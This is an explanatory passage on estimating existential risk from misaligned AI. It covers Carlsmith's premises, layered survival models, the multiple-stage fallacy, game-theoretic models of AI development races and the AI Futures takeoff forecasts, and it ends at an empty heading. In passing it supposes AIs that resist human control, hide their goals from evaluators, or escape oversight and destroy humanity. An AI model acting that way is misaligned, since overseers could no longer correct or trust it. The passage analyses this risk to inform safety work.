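| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
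| All three | about 5% | 77% |

They differ most over what happens after someone has deployed a misaligned system. Soares thinks few AIs would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. AI might pass through that range so quickly that the world never gets a warning of that size. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get. He gives the example of COVID, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He did not expect it to end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

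Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling and was already considering a higher probability for premise 5. But he pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought it improbable because the AI would have to be dangerous to just the right degree.

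Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how much time there will be for alignment work. Soares thinks people will fail at alignment if it is too hard to finish between when the first team has a capable enough AI and when someone deploys one, even if it isn't extraordinarily difficult. Carlsmith expects years of useful work on systems that already resemble the dangerous ones. Much of the gap between 5% and 77% therefore comes from disagreement about how long people will have.

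In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland criticizes the report for focusing on how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Lifland suspects that this makes readers' estimates of the risk too low. The two goals differ because the world could reach 2070 unharmed and still have no reliable way to control its AI systems, so a catastrophe might come in 2071.

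### Four chances to survive

In another breakdown, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to save humanity:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
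- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of each layer in turn, the probability of destruction is

P(T) × P(C, given T) × P(A, given T and C) × P(O, given T, C and A).

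The table shows how this works out for five imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each layer succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
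| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The philosophers also imagine someone who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance. The risk is then between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower figure, which would be right for five layers.)

Cappelen and colleagues do not claim that any of these people is correct, but they conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance would still have to believe that, if both plateaus fail, alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time.

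The case against optimism is that every layer has its own weakness. AI is attracting so much money and talent that a technical plateau is far from certain. A ban requires rival countries and companies to agree, although each would gain by continuing. Powerful AIs may compete with people for resources or resist human control, whatever their final goals are. And every means of oversight depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch.

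Part of this pessimism comes from the timescale of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If oversight had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, it would have about a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years (1 − 0.999^1000). A risk estimate for 2070 can be much lower without contradicting this.

Over such a long period, the first project's AI is one of many that have to be safe. Cappelen and colleagues imagine very intelligent AIs that leave the Earth without hurting anyone. The companies would then try to build AIs that stay and do what people want.

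Success in one layer can even weaken another. In one of the paper's scenarios, safety technology prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The authors do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they think that preventing one can lower the chance of a ban.

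Survival, as they define it, also requires less than a benign outcome does. It excludes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of meaningful human choice, but not an AI that rules the world and leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. A benign outcome is therefore less likely than survival in this model.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style article on Arbital, recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

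Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to warn against listing the stages an outcome requires and multiplying their probabilities. People often estimate every stage from what they know today, when they should estimate the later stages as if the earlier ones had happened. If Trump had won the early contests, for example, he would have been a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little, because they find it hard to imagine how surprised they would be if the earlier stages really happened. Another mistake is to overlook other routes to the same result. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a writer can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

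Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith. He argued that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the overall probability tends towards 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between them.

The same objection applies to lists of what survival requires. Someone who assigns 50% to every condition will conclude that catastrophe is 1.6% likely if the list gives six conditions for catastrophe, and 98.4% likely if it gives six conditions for survival. The two answers differ only because of which outcome the list describes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this reverse error, in which a writer makes an event look likely by listing many separate ways it could happen.

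Soares therefore recommends comparing a list of the conditions for catastrophe with a list of the conditions for survival. For illustration, he supposes that survival until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that none of the three is strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example, or a mediocre research culture might be good enough if the problem is easy.

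Yudkowsky went further and recommended never using this style of reasoning. That seems too strong. The rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

is always true, and the two events need not be independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes use of this when it splits existential risk into the part that comes through some specified catastrophe and the part that does not. Nobody may drop the second part, which could include a gradual and permanent loss of human power, without explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. If a breakdown gives a bad answer, the fault is in its numbers or in what it leaves out.

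Failing to break a claim down can also lead to error. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises can hide conjunctions, so someone who asks only whether AI will destroy humanity may overlook how many things would have to happen first. His example of a real conjunction is winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Someone who judged that story as a whole, and found it vivid, could badly overestimate its probability.

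*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports that people often overestimate the probability that several events will all occur. This bias is the opposite of the one Yudkowsky describes, so we can't assume that a low product is too low.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance of reviving a frozen body was one of Yudkowsky's examples, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman had in fact used conditional probabilities. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the proportions who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison is limited because a business can count its customers at every step, whereas nobody has yet observed a transition to transformative AI.

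Soares anticipates being accused of the same fallacy. He agrees that his fifteen or so conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. A world that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so the chance of success is higher than the product of the separate chances. He writes that the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. But he thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's handling of COVID as evidence.

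### A worked example

Suppose that a benign outcome requires six conditions, and that each has a 0.635 chance of holding. The numbers here are invented, to show how much depends on things other than the length of the list. If the conditions are independent, they all hold with probability

0.635^6 ≈ 0.07.

Now suppose there is a common cause. With probability 0.3 the world is competent, and each condition holds with probability 0.95. With probability 0.7 it is incompetent, and each holds with probability 0.5. Within either kind of world the conditions are independent. The chance of any single condition has not changed:

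0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635.

But the chance that all six hold is

0.3 × 0.95^6 + 0.7 × 0.5^6 ≈ 0.22 + 0.01 = 0.23.

This is more than three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the competent world. With twelve necessary conditions instead of six, the chance would fall to about 0.004 if the conditions were independent, but only to 0.16 with the common cause. The common cause therefore supports Soares's floor, but the floor would stay at 0.3 only if a competent world were certain to meet every condition. With a 0.95 chance of meeting each one, even a competent world would probably fail if there were enough conditions.

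The common cause also explains Silver's mistake. Suppose the first four conditions have held. That is strong evidence of a competent world, whose probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.85, so the chance that the last two conditions also hold is about 0.80. Someone who assumes independence would put that chance at 0.635², or about 0.40.

So far every condition has been indispensable. Suppose instead that one can stand in for another, as a very good technical solution might stand in for good conduct inside the leading organisation. Success now needs four conditions and at least one of the remaining two. With independence, its probability is

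0.635^4 × (1 − 0.365²) ≈ 0.14.

With the common cause, it is

0.3 × 0.95^4 × (1 − 0.05²) + 0.7 × 0.5^4 × (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.28.

A single substitution doubles the chance of success in the independent case, but adds only about a fifth when there is a common cause. Further substitutions make a much bigger difference:

| What success requires | Independent conditions | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All six conditions | 0.07 | 0.23 |
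| Four, and either of the other two | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| At least one from each of three pairs | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Any one of the six | 0.998 | 0.989 |

Every row has six conditions, each with a 0.635 chance of holding, but the probability of success ranges from 7% to nearly 100% across the rows.

Correlation between the conditions raises the chance of success when all of them must hold, but lowers it when they are backups for each other, because an incompetent world may lose all of them at once. In the last row, the chance of failure is about 0.2% if the conditions are independent and 1.1% with the common cause, which is nearly five times as high. Similarly, someone who estimates the four layers in *AI Survival Stories* separately will be too optimistic if the same rivalry between countries that prevents a ban also leads companies to neglect alignment and oversight.

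### What would settle the number

The number of conditions in a list depends partly on how the writer divides them. A writer can split any condition with a 0.635 chance into two steps with a chance of about 0.8 each, estimating the second on the assumption that the first holds. Splitting six such conditions this way gives twelve, with the same overall probability. That probability falls only if the writer splits the conditions without raising the individual estimates.

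A fixed list of conditions with an agreed probability for each does not determine the probability that all of them hold. If six necessary conditions each have a 0.635 chance, the probability that all six hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.635. It is 0.635 if they always hold or fail together, and 0 if at least one of them fails in every possible case. Estimating each condition more precisely does not resolve this. That requires knowing how likely each condition is once the earlier ones have held, which conditions can replace others, and what the list leaves out.

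Some of this can be investigated. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, goes through the usual argument for catastrophe and describes what the world might look like if a given gap in it matters. For example, people cannot give an AI exactly the goals they want, but the argument requires the error to be large enough to cause disaster, and nobody knows how large that is. If small errors are harmless, AIs trained to care about what particular people care about should mostly seem to do so. If AIs do not naturally come to pursue a goal single-mindedly, training should not unexpectedly produce systems that do. Observations like these bear on several of Carlsmith's premises at once, though an AI that hides its goals could produce some of the same evidence.

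It would also help to know the common causes. Carlsmith advises that a factor driving several premises should become a premise itself. In the worked example, that means asking first whether the world is competent. The probability that all six conditions hold depends heavily on the chance of a competent world. If that chance were 0.1 rather than 0.3, the probability would be 0.09, and if it were 0.6, the probability would be 0.45.

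Common causes also affect how much a good first project is worth. Suppose one of the six necessary conditions is that the first team cares about safety. Someone who learns that it does should raise their estimate of the chance of success from 0.23 to 0.36, mostly because a caring team is a sign of a competent world. But if a rich donor made the team care by replacing its leaders, and nothing else changed, the chance would rise only to 0.25, because the other five conditions would be no more likely than before. Evidence that careful projects tend to do well therefore does not show how much good it would do to make one project careful.

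Humanity's general competence is hard to measure and harder to change. Competitive pressure is another possible common cause that could make many of Soares's conditions fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards. It could also shorten the time for alignment research, make leaks more tempting and stop developers from pausing when they see a warning sign.

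## Mathematical models of races between developers

Competitive pressure could make many of the conditions for a safe outcome fail together. Game theorists model this pressure by specifying each developer's goals and options, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing only its own. These models show when a developer that fears disaster would still cut corners on safety, but they can't measure how dangerous the real race is.

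### Racing to the Precipice

Several later models build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The race has four steps:

1. Each team draws a capability, c, at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely.
2. It chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (full).
3. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
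4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Only the winning team's precautions matter, because no other team finishes. The parameter µ sets how much capability counts relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. This seldom makes up for a gap in capability if µ is 10, but it can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest if µ is 0.5.

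| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The parameter e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without malice, for example if it expects its rival to set up a dictatorship.

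With two teams, if P is a team's chance of winning, s its precaution and t its rival's, its expected payoff is

P × s + (1 − P) × t × (1 − e).

All of the danger in this model comes from rivalry. No team wants a disaster or gains from speed for its own sake, so a team with no rivals would take full precautions.

How much precaution two teams take depends on what they know. Suppose they know nothing about either team's capability, both choose s, and one considers cutting its precaution by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than letting the rival win. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

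ε × s × e / µ = ε / 2, so s = µ / (2e),

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and µ = 1, both teams take half precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With µ = 2 they take full precautions and there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, each team's equilibrium precaution is s = c / (1 + e), again capped at 1. The more capable team always wins, and weak teams take the biggest risks. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its precaution averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

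If both capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's advantage, Δ. The weaker team can win only by cutting its precaution below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. That is worth doing if s − Δ is more than s × (1 − e), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its rival from trying only if

s ≤ Δ / e.

Enmity (e) is how much the teams mind each other's success. When e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.4 takes a 60% risk of disaster, and a leader with an advantage of 1 or more takes none. When e = 0.5, an advantage of 0.5 is enough for full precautions. In this model, a large lead lets a team be careful, and the lead it needs is smaller when enmity is lower.

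The paper's general formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

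Risk falls as capability becomes more important to winning (higher µ), because teams then gain less by cutting corners on safety. Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. For example, with enmity between teams of e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

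Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. They then choose their precautions for an average race, whereas teams that know each other's capabilities sometimes find that they are almost level, so a small cut in precautions decides who wins. A race with public capabilities is risky if the top two teams are close, which is much more common at high µ than the risky case under private knowledge, where every team must be weak. However, if enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as in the fourth row.

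Lower enmity reduces risk in all three cases, but not always to zero. When teams know only their own capability, each team's precaution s approaches its capability c as enmity shrinks. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk therefore never falls below a third while enmity is above zero. Teams that barely care about winning end up with nearly equal scores, so a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting precaution slightly. This odd result depends on the highest score always winning, regardless of luck.

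### What one careful team can do

*Racing to the Precipice* gives every team the same enmity and lets each choose freely. The same payoffs also show what happens if one team binds itself to full precautions. Take two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with e = 1 and µ = 1. Without the promise both choose 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If one team commits to s = 1, its rival wins with probability 1 − s²/2, where s is now the rival's precaution, so the rival maximises

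s × (1 − s²/2).

The careful team's best choice is s = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The rival then takes more care, because it no longer needs to cut much safety to win. The rival wins two thirds of the time, but the chance of disaster falls to about 12% and the careful team's expected payoff rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

The careful team's promise to keep its precautions has to be binding, because once the rival has relaxed, the team would do even better by cutting them. Good intentions might not be enough to make the team keep its promise, since it can tell itself that winning matters more.

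Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that commitment can help. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

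The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they can expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI. A firm that stayed out would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else, and would give up any chance of the prize. This may explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still invest billions in it. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it, more resources raise the risk.

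The University of Chicago article reports that if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging. It models three labs during takeoff, and assumes that at full speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each lab puts half its computing power into making AI more capable. If one lab cuts that share almost to zero, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule binding all three to the same low share would stretch takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%, so one lab slowing down alone achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would.

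One reason for the difference from the two-team example is that Gan's careful lab leaves two others still racing each other. Each lab also weighs delay differently from a common rule. With N labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed does to everyone. With Gan's numbers the threshold is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule.

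The contrast is smaller in absolute terms if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Rivals also do not always slow down when one lab does. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

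### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how improving everyone's safety methods can fail to make a race safer. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, until the state has mastered the technology completely. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

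In an example with low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version before mastering the technology if each deployment has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Research that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous, even though Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. A bigger reduction would still make the race safer, as would any reduction if the states were already using their most powerful versions, which is more likely when enmity is high.

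In Gan's model, safety research reduces risk, but less than it should, because labs respond by doing more capability research. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. A common rule with the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4%.

Stafford and colleagues also qualify the idea that a lead makes a race safer. Consider a simplified version in which the state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. Let w be the chance that deploying now would win, and d the chance that it would cause a disaster. Deploying is worth it if

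w × e > d × (1 − e).

If w is 20% and d is 10%, this holds once enmity is above one third. If the state is so far behind that w is close to zero, it gives up. A very large lead is therefore reassuring, but a moderate lead over a bitter rival can be more dangerous than a tie, because a rival that catches up can use a version it understands better. The leader may respond by cutting precautions and deploying early itself, to end the race before the other side's carelessness causes a disaster.

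There is some experimental support for the claim that falling behind makes developers less safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe choices earned players more in each round but added to a risk of losing everything at the end. Players who fell behind became less safe, as the title says. Because the loss fell only on the player who took the risk, the experiment did not test whether people would risk everyone's survival.

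A leader can also use its advantage to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only when the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

### Luck, secrecy and trust

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that rivals should know as little as possible about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this depends on luck. They keep the trade-off between safety and performance but give the weaker performer some chance of winning. If k is a state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety investment, state 1 wins with probability

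exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2)).

The parameter m is decisiveness, which measures how much a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10. *Racing to the Precipice* models the extreme case in which m is infinite and the leader always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When two states know they are equally capable and enmity is at its maximum, a state that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by m × ε/4, where m measures how decisive the race is. Balancing this gain against the added risk, each state chooses s = 2/m whenever m is at least 2. At m = 2 both take full precautions, and at m = 10 the chance of disaster is 80%.

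When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger except when decisiveness is high, so a race is usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. They also find that races are more dangerous when the loser's work can cause a disaster too, because each state's safety efforts then partly benefit its rival.

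These are all one-off choices. Openness has a further advantage if developers can watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g) × α. Writing λ for the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate, there are three cases:

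| Hazard | With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| λ between the two thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

Purely selfish firms will therefore slow down if the danger to their own profits is great enough. A firm that also counts the harm to everyone else has more to lose from racing, so it will slow down more readily. But in the middle case, a firm that wants to slow down may still race if it expects its rival to race.

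In this model, a leading firm may pause and let its rival catch up if safety is only slightly behind. If safety is far behind, the firm keeps racing, because waiting sacrifices too much profit and still leaves it exposed to danger for a long time. Secrecy makes it harder to sustain an agreement to advance only as fast as safety. Suppose safety advances at half of the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months. If it breaks the agreement, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices.

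*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, arguing that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to cooperate. The promise of a decisive military advantage, for example, invites the kind of preventive attack that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of. The race also makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI, and the power the AI gives the winner could undermine the winner's own democracy.

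They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is in how a state ranks the outcomes, with 4 as the best:

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 1 | 1 |

Racing is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the rival does, but in a trust dilemma the better choice depends on p, the probability that the rival will hold back. If we treat the rankings as payoffs, holding back is worth 1 + 3p and racing is worth 2 + p, so the state should hold back if p is above one half. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate what a winner would gain and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

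Which table applies depends on what governments believe. A government that is confident it can get superintelligence before anyone attacks, and control it, may well prefer racing alone to every other outcome. It would then race even if it were assured that its rival would not.

If a race is a trust dilemma, a little trust may not be enough to prevent disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop developing if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, rational firms almost always stop. Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can hurt when trust is moderate, because it tempts each firm to wait for confirmation before stopping itself.

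### What the models assume

Most of these models have a single finish line. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, so a team that comes second with a safer system has no influence. If several AIs matter, teams lose less by coming second and have less reason to neglect safety, but the later systems also have to be safe. The two models by Fudenberg and Koh have no finish line, although a single disaster still ends the game for both firms.

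The models also assume that developers know how much a given delay improves safety, but a real team cannot set its chance of success to a chosen value such as 0.8. Some precautions may barely slow a team down, for instance if the work that removes a dangerous flaw also makes the product more reliable. Others may take months and achieve nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead of 1 lets a team take what it believes are full precautions. If those precautions still leave a 30% chance of disaster, a larger lead or better intentions would not reduce it.

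Finally, developers in these models understand the danger and respond to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, high risk leads firms to slow down only because they know the risk is high. A firm that believed the hazard was 0.3 when it was 1.5 would race where an informed firm would not. People may not respond to risk as the theory predicts even when it is part of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han planned a comparison of races with different levels of risk, but the data did not support the difference they expected. Players' general willingness to take risks did not explain their choices either.

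## Forecasting models: how long the window might be

Race models usually take the length of the takeoff as given. Gan's model, for instance, assumes a takeoff would last 18 months at full speed. Forecasters try to estimate the length because there may be no further chance to find and fix a flaw once superintelligence exists.

The most detailed forecasting model is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario "AI 2027". The model simulates a leading AI company many times, with different settings for factors such as the supply of chips and the difficulty of finding new ideas.

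### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A new algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a given ability counts as much as twice the hardware. Software improves through a loop:

1. People and AIs write code, which determines how fast the company can set up experiments.
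2. The experiments run on a limited supply of computing power.
3. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment yields.
4. Better software and more hardware produce AIs that are better at coding and have better taste, and the loop starts again.

The model's main milestones are these:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding |
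| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI with the taste of the best human researcher, which can do all AI research without people |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI ("expert-level AI" below) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

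Faster coding matters less as the takeoff proceeds, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. A very fast takeoff then depends on the AI's research taste, since an AI with better taste gets more out of the same experiments. Each doubling of capability needs more research effort than the last because the easy ideas have already been found. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it doesn't, the takeoff slows until the company gets more hardware.

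The simulated takeoffs vary enormously for this reason, and a toy calculation shows why. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings away, the first takes six months, and each one takes f times as long as the one before. The total in months is

6 × (1 + f + f² + ... + f⁹).

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | With a month of retraining for each |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last (f = 0.5) | 12 months | 22 months |
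| 20% less time (f = 0.8) | 27 months | 37 months |
| The same time (f = 1) | 60 months | 70 months |
| 20% more time (f = 1.2) | 156 months | 166 months |

A fairly small change in f, from 0.8 to 1.2, turns a takeoff of just over two years into one of 13.

The last column illustrates a change that the AI Futures Project made in 2026. In earlier versions of the model, a company benefited from better software immediately, but in reality it has to train a new AI with that software first. In the example, a month of retraining per doubling almost doubles the length of the fastest takeoff but lengthens the slowest by only 6%. Similarly, the AI Futures Project found that including training time mainly reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs. A company could save time by putting several improvements into one training run, but the company's research would depend on the older AI until that run finished.

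Epoch AI's *Longest Training Run* reports that the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A two-month takeoff would require training runs much shorter than today's, or improvements that a company can add to an AI it has already trained.

### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

The full model is hard to check by hand, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives a three-number version for the first milestone, the Automated Coder. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers today. A speed-up of 1x means no help, so the quantity that grows is the speed-up minus one.

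Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2x now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x when coding is fully automated. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months,

which from August 2026 leads to May 2028. Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up at full automation | Months to go |
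|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 |

Nobody can observe the threshold yet, but it makes little difference to the forecast. The doubling time and the present speed-up matter much more, and the evidence for both is poor. METR's study of programmers found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4x. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a compromise between these figures.

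The doubling time depends on the same staff surveys. Reported speed-ups rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the speed-up minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and adjusting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because some colleagues thought the growth was slower. If employees exaggerate by a constant factor, the trend may still be about right, but not if they exaggerate more with each new model.

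The AI Futures Project has two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less impressive because the same people chose all the inputs, and they say they may have leaned towards the answers they already believed.

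### The forecasts and how they moved

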